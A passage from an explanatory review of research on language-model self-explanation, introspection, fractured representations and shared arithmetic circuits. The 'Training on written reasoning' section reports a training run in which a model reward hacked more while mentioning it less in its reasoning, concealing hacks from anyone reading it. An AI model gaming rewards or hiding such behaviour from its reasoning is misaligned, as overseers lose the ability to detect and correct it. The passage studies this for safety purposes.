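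*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at suggesting changes to an input that would change their decision. But a prompt that guided the models with a rationale made the suggested changes less likely to change the decision, even though they were smaller and closer to what people would pick.

### Training a model to describe its own activations

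*From Plausible to Actionable* claims that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. If that were strictly true, training could at best make their explanations good guesses. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can link a model's explanations to those processes.

Researchers used existing interpretability methods to produce correct answers to three types of question about a model, then trained models to give those answers.

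| Question | How the researchers obtained the correct answer |
|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | They searched for the description that best predicted when it was active |
| What happens if we replace this activation? | They patched it and recorded the new output |
| What happens if we delete part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B"? | They deleted it and recorded the new output |

For the feature question, the researchers inserted the feature's vector into the explaining model as if it were a word. If the feature was active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". In the main experiment, several models learned to explain Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model compared their descriptions of 1,550 new features with the reference descriptions. In a harder test, the explainers described whole activations from ordinary text. The score for this test is the correlation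 between the activity predicted from each description and the actual activity. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random translation at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
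| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained model outperformed a method that copies the description of the nearest known feature, so training evidently taught it more than a list of known features. It needed only 0.8% of the training data to match that method. It also explained its own activations better than Llama-3.1-70B did, a larger and far more capable model.

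Li and colleagues' term for this, privileged access, is questionable because Llama-3-8B, a different model, described Llama-3.1-8B's activations as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, and Li and colleagues themselves find that explanations improve with the similarity between the two models. The larger model was also at a disadvantage because its vectors have a different length, so it had to learn to translate Llama-3.1-8B's vectors while learning the task. Starting it with a better translation nearly tripled its score on whole activations, and it might have caught up with an even better one.

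The feature task also differs from explaining an answer, because the researchers give the model a vector and ask what it means. A model explaining its own answer would have to find the relevant activations itself. Predicting the effect of deleting part of the prompt is closer to explaining an answer. A model that could reliably predict that its answer would change without "Hint: B" could tell the user that the hint mattered. Li and colleagues report that models have an advantage in explaining themselves on this task too.

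Another approach rewards explanations for their usefulness without checking them against the activations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to give explanations that help an outside judge predict their behaviour. In its example, a model says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If accurate, this explanation would show a developer exactly when the model refuses too much and when too little. Such training could make explanations much more useful for predicting behaviour, but the judge never sees whether the model works the way it describes.

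### Translating activations into English and back

Li and colleagues needed a reference description for each training feature. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no correct descriptions. They use two adapted copies of a model. A verbaliser turns an activation vector into a few short English phrases, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from those phrases. If h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises

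‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser gets more reward for its description when the reconstruction is better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector.

They object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. At a party, "the woman drinking champagne" can direct you to the right guest even if her glass contains cider. Similarly, a false description could let the reconstructor find the right vector, and the verbaliser would get its full reward. Low reconstruction error doesn't even require readable English. The descriptions are readable because the developers first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the preceding text and then penalised it for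 drifting from that style. This training is another reason for doubt, because the verbaliser might describe what the text is about and omit what the model is doing with it.

The objection is right about the training objective, but Anthropic's researchers also had other evidence. In one case, the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse indicated that the model was planning to end the next line with the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts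 but untranslated responses.

These checks make the particular descriptions credible. Anthropic advises looking for themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld are more persuasive about claims that go beyond the checks. Some descriptions include the claim that a model believes it is being tested. The researchers compared tests with real use, and also edited prompts to make them more realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected. But an activation that only tracked whether the prompt looked artificial would have changed in the same way. The checks therefore support a link between the activation and the artificial setting, but the verbaliser supplied the word "believes".

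### Experiments on introspection

Other researchers have tested whether models can report on themselves without a translator. *What Would Falsify It?* summarises several of these experiments. Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than another equally capable model can. Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a running model and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

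Lindsey's method has an advantage over hint studies. The concept never appears in the prompt, so a model that names it can't have read it there. But a correct report shows only that the model can detect an artificial disturbance. The model might not have comparable access to the ordinary activations that produce a sum or a medical recommendation.

Singh and colleagues count a result as introspection only if the input alone could not explain it. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the earlier positive results they re-examined failed when compared with predictions from the input alone and with controls that used changed labels. Binder and colleagues' comparison raises a similar concern, because a model might predict itself better than another model can simply because the same tendencies produce both the prediction and the behaviour, without any introspection. Li and colleagues' results with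 Llama-3-8B support this concern, since a closely related model did just as well.

### Training on written reasoning

Training can also weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour. Google found this in one of its own training runs, which put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it got a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

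Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the final 126. Mentioned hacks would therefore have fallen by only a tenth, while unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model mentioned hacks would have thought the problem was going away.

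Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and was not used for any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

The result is also a reason for caution when training models to give better explanations. If developers reward reports for looking good, or punish them for looking bad, they train the model's wording regardless of whether it matches what the model does. They can encourage accurate reports by checking them against the model's activations or behaviour and rewarding those that match.

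### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation only loosely connected to the answer could still help a reader judge whether the answer is right. Haiku's account of carrying does, because anyone can check the arithmetic. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't easily check. The participants were high-school graduates, who judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

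| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The table in Palod and colleagues' paper doesn't really support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing R1's full reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones, so it did inform them. Summaries also made people more likely to accept right answers, and less likely to accept wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong,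 which Palod and colleagues call false trust, was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%, against 41% to 44% in the others), although they say that explanations increased it.

The sample is also small. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points. The increases of 14 or 15 points in accepting right answers are about two standard errors. The drop of 7 points in accepting wrong answers, which is the main evidence for two-sided arguments, is only about one and could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are a sensible idea but need a larger trial.

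*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a bigger benefit from ordinary explanations. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, and explanations from a model improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But the overall gain could have come entirely from cases where the model was right, so we can't tell from it whether people would notice when the model was wrong.

The clearest sign of persuasion in Palod and colleagues' study is in how participants rated the explanations. When participants found R1's reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They rated the full reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided arguments helpful in 83%. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote those arguments after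 R1 had answered, so they played no part in producing R1's answers.

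## Identical outputs from differently organised networks

Nobody can check what a language model does with every possible input, let alone what each of its neurons does. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying networks so small that one picture shows a network's output for every input. They compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture but are organised very differently inside.

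### Two ways to get the same skull

Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The inputs are the horizontal position x, the vertical position y, the distance d from the centre and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel of a 256-by-256 grid draws the whole picture, which therefore records the network's response to all its inputs. A single neuron's output at every pixel also forms an image, which shows that neuron's full behaviour.

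The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites, and the site then mutated and crossed the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from, and often had no fixed target in mind. The networks started small, and some mutations added neurons or connections.

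Kumar and colleagues produced the second skull by gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes many small adjustments to the weights. To make the comparison fair, they gave both networks the same architecture. The evolved network was irregular, with some connections skipping several layers, so they rearranged it into ordinary layers and added neurons that pass a value along unchanged through each skipped layer. This left the computation unchanged. They then trained a second network with this architecture, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to match the first skull.

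The two skulls look the same. Gradient descent could in principle have found the evolved solution, since it is one possible setting of the layered network's weights. The conversion to layers was also necessary in practice, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the original irregular wiring.

### What the neurons look like

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. It has only 24 distinct neuron images, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show fine, irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

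A little mathematics shows why this matters. Picbreeder's networks can include neurons that compute

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

which has the same value at x and −x. If the later layers receive x only through g, the colour of a pixel is f(g(x), y, d), and the two sides of the picture match whatever weights f contains. If the later layers use x directly, the two sides match only when many weights balance each other, and changing one of them can upset the balance. The real skull is slightly lopsided, so its network must also use x in some other way, but most of the drawing appears to go through symmetric neurons.

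### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues tested this with weight sweeps on pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. In each sweep, they varied one weight over a range of values, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value.

| Picture | Network from Picbreeder | Network from gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink | Changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways |
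| Butterfly | The butterfly changes shape while its wings keep matching | The wings often stop matching |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around without changing the rest | Weights that change the apple's size also change its stem |

The trained butterfly illustrates what Kumar and colleagues call fracture. Both wings follow one pattern, but the network encodes them separately, so a change to one does not carry over to the other. The trained apple illustrates entanglement, in which things that should be independent affect each other. In one sweep, the colour of the stem changed with the colour of the background. A network with both faults has a fractured entangled representation (FER). The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent things separate. Kumar and colleagues compare FER to software full of copied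 code and UFR to a program that defines each function once.

The paper gives no numerical score for the difference between the networks, so readers have to judge it by eye. For these three pictures, the difference is large enough that this is not a serious problem. The table describes sweeps that the researchers selected to show both kinds of network at their best, though they say the selection is broadly representative and have published all the sweeps.

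A better objection is that the trained network might be just as orderly if we looked at combinations of neurons rather than single ones. Kumar and colleagues recombined the skull network's activations using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and the images became only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one divides up the activations. The evolved network still produced sensible variations, while the trained one produced distortions. Networks built only from ReLU neurons, a more conventional type, were also disorganised.

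### Whether the comparison was fair

The experiment shows that two networks can give the same outputs and be organised very differently. One pair is enough to prove this, and unlike Block's conversation machine, these networks exist. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, makes the more general point that internal mechanisms that fit the same observations can respond differently when someone changes a part. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit the network or train it further, though not to someone who only wants to look at the skull.

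It is much harder to say why the networks differ, because the training method is not the only difference between them. People chose the evolved pictures, and people like symmetry. More importantly, Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutants, many of which differed from their parents in their weights. A network whose mutants mostly produced bad pictures would have had few descendants, so weight sweeps test the evolved networks on the kind of change they were bred to survive. The evolved organisation is no less real for that, but the trained networks only had to match the colours of pixels, and nothing in their training prepared them for the test they failed.

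The networks' histories also differ. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues think it was crucial that symmetry came first. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target and no people choosing. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. The evolutionary algorithm alone therefore does not explain the tidy networks, but the experiment both removed the people and added a target, so it can't show which change mattered.

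*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) offers a way to test whether orderly networks depend on human taste. It reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process images and text, in place of human visitors. The aim was to recreate the original site's conditions, not necessarily the quality of the networks' representations. A useful next step would be to run weight sweeps on the resulting networks to see whether they are as orderly as the originals. If they are, human taste could not be essential, although the models may have learned some of that taste from people.

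The comparison with language models is also difficult because each network learned only one picture. A network that draws only one skull gains little from encoding the symmetry of skulls, whereas a language model is trained on millions of texts in which the same regularities recur. Kumar and colleagues accept that training a network on many skulls might produce a unified representation, or might just produce a larger disorganised one with a lower error, and they leave the experiment to others.

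### Attempts to measure and reduce fracture

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the weight sweep into a score. They nudge each non-zero weight in turn and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is

number of weights that pass / number of non-zero weights

They also tried removing redundant neurons from networks trained by gradient descent. Within each layer, they looked for pairs of neurons that produced nearly the same image, deleted one of each pair at random, retrained the network and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons became visibly more symmetric. This method scored above zero on all three Picbreeder pictures, while three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on each, so the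 result evidently depends on which connections remain as well as how many.

The score is an imperfect measure of organisation. A weight that does almost nothing will pass, and so may a weight that feeds one of two redundant copies, because the other copy can preserve the picture. Fracture includes redundancy by definition, so a fractured network could in principle get a good score. Pruning reduces this problem by removing near-duplicates.

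Do and colleagues also trained a single network on three pictures, with the same pruning, and the tidy structure disappeared. This discouraging result is the closest we have to the missing experiment with many skulls. But three different pictures have less in common than three skulls, so the network had less to gain from sharing structure between them.

Their mathematical argument is less convincing than their experiments. They claim that at the ideal width and depth, nearly all the weight settings that draw the picture well are also well organised. Their formula gives only an upper limit on this share:

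W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L − 1)))

W is the number of neurons per layer, L the number of layers, and P the number of basic parts in the picture. For seven parts that each combine two inputs, the paper gives the ideal size as W = 14 and L = 3. For these values the limit is about 1.6 in a billion, which contradicts the claim that the share is close to one.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to prevent fracture during training. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original study. Their method adds a second network, an autoencoder, which has to compress the first network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The first network trains to minimise

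task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term matters. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this favours regular neurons. The autoencoder learns only from the activations that it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them.

In successful runs on the butterfly, many more neurons were symmetric, though the results depended on the random starting weights and the butterfly's body came out slightly worse. These runs suggest that gradient descent can produce orderly networks. However, one of the two versions shown has many redundant neurons, so although its neurons are regular, the network is not unified because it encodes the same thing many times.

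Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, training each one on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such models often memorise the training problems quickly and only start to solve the others much later, a pattern known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median run took 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the autoencoder cut this to 8,000 steps.

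Regular representations may not account for all of this large speed-up. In another version, the autoencoder cut the median to 13,000 steps, but an autoencoder with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, still cut it to 33,000. Solving unseen problems is good evidence against pure memorisation, but it only shows that the outputs are correct. A transformer could solve every problem with a collection of separate rules, just as the trained skull network gets every pixel right.

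There is no agreed way to measure FER in a large model. Weight sweeps work on a picture of a skull because anyone can see what should stay the same, but no single picture shows everything a language model does. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tested several existing measures of entanglement on artificial data where the right answer was known. One widely used score fell almost to zero under even moderate entanglement, so it could not distinguish moderate from severe cases. None of the measures detected when one underlying factor could be worked out from two others.

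### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues present FER in language models as a hypothesis. They support it mainly with tasks that a model can do in one context but not in another.

| Model | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adding 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers | Adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese |
| GPT-4o | Replacing every other number in a list | Replacing every other word in a sentence |
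| GPT-4o | Drawing a man's hand with an extra thumb | Drawing an ape's hand with an extra thumb |

GPT-3 answered 9 in all three trials with stationery and 10 in all three with birds. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that it used different procedures. The result is suggestive, but a single procedure could also give both answers if GPT-3 extracted the numbers less reliably from the sentence about birds. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but it may have either one general procedure or several that cover more cases. The skull experiment gives reason to be wary of inferring a network's organisation from its outputs, whether they are wrong or right.

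The two GPT-4o comparisons are weaker still. In one, the model had to replace the first word of "I am coming for tomorrow that way" but keep the second. Almost any other subject makes "am" ungrammatical, and GPT-4o changed it to "are" or "were" every time. In two of the three trials that was its only mistake. The list of numbers contained no such conflict, so the two tasks were not equivalent. In the comparison involving thumbs, two of the three apes were also missing fingers, so the model may have been bad at drawing apes' hands.

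Studies of models' internals provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encoded the state of the board, which looked like a coherent grasp of the game, but later analysis found that the model updated this encoding with many narrow rules, some of which applied only to particular squares. They also cite Haiku's use of rough sizes when adding numbers, though this example is less clear-cut because Haiku used the same "6 plus 9" feature for sums and for dates in citations. Elhelo and colleagues' finding that models encode one fact separately in different formats also fits the hypothesis, subject to the reservations above.

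Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence on language models as contradictory. They cite findings that activations for days of the week, colours and counts form regular geometric shapes, as one would expect from an orderly representation, and Nick Cammarata's suggestion in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that networks are easier to understand than people had thought. But they also cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training text and fractured ones of subjects with little. This is plausible, and more useful than asking whether a whole model is fractured, but nobody has tested it directly.

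### The edges of knowledge

The original paper's most testable prediction rests on the same idea. Kumar and colleagues expected FER to do most harm in "the borderlands of human knowledge", where there is little training text and a model has to extend general principles to new cases. A model with fractured principles would show "a clumsiness in grappling with novel material".

The nearest evidence in Kumar and colleagues' paper comes from tasks that differ from familiar ones in a single respect. They cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that language models reason well under standard conditions but struggle under unusual ones, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. Addition in base 9 works the same way, except that you carry at nine, so you write 5 + 6 as 12. A model with one general method of addition should need to change only the number at which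 it carries. Some models also did worse when researchers changed only the numbers in a popular set of school mathematics problems.

Both results fit the prediction but only weakly support it. Base 9 is unfamiliar but nowhere near the edge of human knowledge, and most people would also be slow and error-prone in it at first. A model could also fail in base 9 because it has a single, unfractured method of addition that always carries at ten. These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how current models would do.

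Sheppard and colleagues argue that when training data are scarce, many different functions fit equally well, and many of those are likely to be fractured. They note that the number of steps a network needs for grokking rises exponentially as its training data shrink. They also cite an argument that language models memorise until their training data are large enough for the model's size, and only then begin to generalise. Both points concern the total amount of training data, so applying them to one thinly covered subject within an enormous collection of text requires a further inference.

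A model's successes and failures in research don't show by themselves whether it has one general grasp of a subject. A model's proof of a new theorem may come from such a grasp, or from many separate techniques that the model connected by writing out its reasoning. The proof may also follow many failed attempts that its readers never see. A model that keeps reusing familiar ideas may have a fractured grasp of the subject, or it may have learned in training that familiar ideas are usually good enough.

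To test the prediction properly, researchers would need an open model with searchable training text. They could choose some subjects with plenty of text and others with little, measure how much the model reuses the same internal parts within each subject, and see whether that reuse predicts success on new problems better than the amount of text does.

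## Evidence that models reuse one mechanism across tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Llama 3.1 8B uses the same adding mechanism for months, days of the week, hours of the day and ordinary sums. For example, when asked what month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in the single pass that produces its answer.

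Llama does the sum in layer 18, but at the position where it forms its answer, Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle of months until layers 22 to 25. This is evidence against a method that earlier work had suggested. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama could have started at August and moved six places round.

### Swapping sums and months

To trace the calculation, they searched the activations for a few directions that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month, and copied the activations along those directions from one prompt into another. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage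 points, while swaps of the final answer worked almost every time. The MLP had evidently combined the starting month and the number of months to get the answer.

The most convincing tests copied activations between different tasks. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, and such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and swaps in this direction succeeded in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers when copied into a sum. Representing months only as positions on a circle would have lost this difference. These results are more persuasive because the researchers chose the directions separately for each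 task, without selecting for transfer between tasks.

The swaps also helped to explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, Llama can fail to say what month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions Llama had got wrong into sums, the model still gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. It could often add the numbers but not convert the total into a month. The researchers did not work out how the model makes this conversion.

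### Numbers on circles

Llama represents a number by its positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so the positions repeat every T numbers. The table gives each position as the remainder after dividing the number by the period.

| Period | 6 | 8 | 14 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
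| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

To compute 6 + 8, the model adds separately on each circle. With period 5, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add to 4. With period 10, 6 + 8 wraps round to 4. These two results fit 4 and 24 as well as 14, so the model also needs larger circles. It uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 whatever the length of the cycle in the question, and these periods suit ordinary decimal numbers.

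The circles with short periods make the answer more precise. On the circle with period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. The circles also explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The two numbers have the same position on all six circles, because 100 is a multiple of every period.

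Adding two angles involves multiplication. If the angles are A and B, the horizontal position of their sum is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Llama's gated neurons can multiply two quantities, an operation Zhang's proof about ReLU networks does not cover. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons in the adding mechanism multiply a value based on the starting point by one based on the amount to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the two numbers.

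Models besides Llama also represent numbers this way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add by rotating it. But the evidence that one set of neurons is used for several tasks comes only from Llama 3.1 8B.

### The 28 neurons

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86%, mostly because of mistakes with large numbers.

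The paper slightly overstates the overlap when it describes the 28 neurons as shared by all the tasks. By its own threshold, 26 neurons matter for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these except one neuron for hours are among the 28 for addition. Sums about weekdays are small, so the model may not need the neurons for the larger circles. The test also left every other layer intact, so the 28 neurons are essential to the mechanism but not all of it.

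### What changing the circles shows

Feucht and colleagues also tried to control the model's answer by moving the activations to new positions on the circles. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the activations to the positions for 6 should make the model answer June. These changes usually produced the intended answers, even though the researchers had found the circles using only ordinary sums.

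However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. This shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they do so at their usual size. Goodfire's summary of its own research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete, but concludes that "the proof is in the steering". The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they used activations that the model had produced itself.

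A follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama on questions that went up to 95 months ahead, and it got 36.3% right. Training it to place the starting month and the number of months more exactly on their circles, without rewarding correct answers, raised accuracy to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But copying only the sharper circles into the original model barely changed its accuracy, from 36.3% to 37.3%.

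The training must therefore have improved something besides the circles, so blurred circles alone don't explain the model's errors. It may have improved the conversion from sum to month, since the original model often had the right total when it gave the wrong month.

### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

Researchers have also found reusable steps outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. Its attribution graph included an intermediate step that a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not need. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin.

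To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered Sacramento. The step from state to capital worked on an input taken from another question, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not do. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the step may work most readily for states.

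The graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Other models may depend more on such shortcuts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that correct answers to two-step questions consistently involved a direct link between the subject and the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the intermediate item clearly represented by the fifth layer of a model trained on such questions. These findings are compatible because a model can use both an intermediate step and a shortcut for the same question, as Haiku did.

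### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. Separate features tracked the language of the question.

The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. As with Llama's circles, the change had to be unnaturally strong, at about four times the normal activation or more. The result is still good evidence of a shared mechanism, because an edit based on English alone worked in French and Chinese.

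To test how widely Haiku shares features across languages, Anthropic researchers compared the features active in paragraphs on many subjects with those active in translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that larger models share more, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

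Haiku's shared features led more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English had a special role. This evidence supports a more modest claim than Anthropic's suggestion that Claude may have a kind of universal "language of thought".

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied arithmetic in four models, including Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, however, concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make certain answers more likely, rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising every sum.

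When a model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives 158, but together the rules make it the most likely answer. For each of the four arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues selected the 3,200 most important neurons across 16 layers and matched 91% of them to rules of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

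The model made mistakes when its rules gave too little total support to the correct answer. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected fewer. A person who carries digits correctly doesn't make mistakes this way.

The two accounts of Llama overlap. One account treats a neuron that responds to even sums as a simple rule, while the other treats it as part of the circle with period 2. Feucht and colleagues add that neurons with the same period work together, so that their combined output points to the right place on the circle. Neurons that look unordered when researchers sort them one at a time may show more structure when studied in groups.

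The circles probably don't replace all of the rules, though. They can't distinguish 58 from 158, for example, but a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 can. Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers up to 1,000, where such ranges matter more than in questions about months. They also argued that circular features were only part of the mechanism, and Todd and colleagues' failed repair is consistent with this.

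A mechanism doesn't have to be elegant to be shared. If Llama used one untidy collection of rules for sums, months and hours, that would still count as reuse. But sharing has limits, since about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as separate circuits.

### Three tiers of understanding

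Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to judge such mixed evidence. They divide understanding into three tiers, each of which requires different evidence.

| Tier | What the model must have | Evidence | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that unites many descriptions of the same thing | The feature responds to all the descriptions, responds most strongly only to that thing, and affects what the model writes | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
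| State of the world | Connections between features that represent facts, which may need updating | Researchers can read the facts from the activations, and changing them changes the output to match | A model that tracks an Othello board |
| Principled | A compact circuit for a rule that connects many facts | The circuit gives right answers on new cases, and the model depends on it | A small network that learned modular addition |

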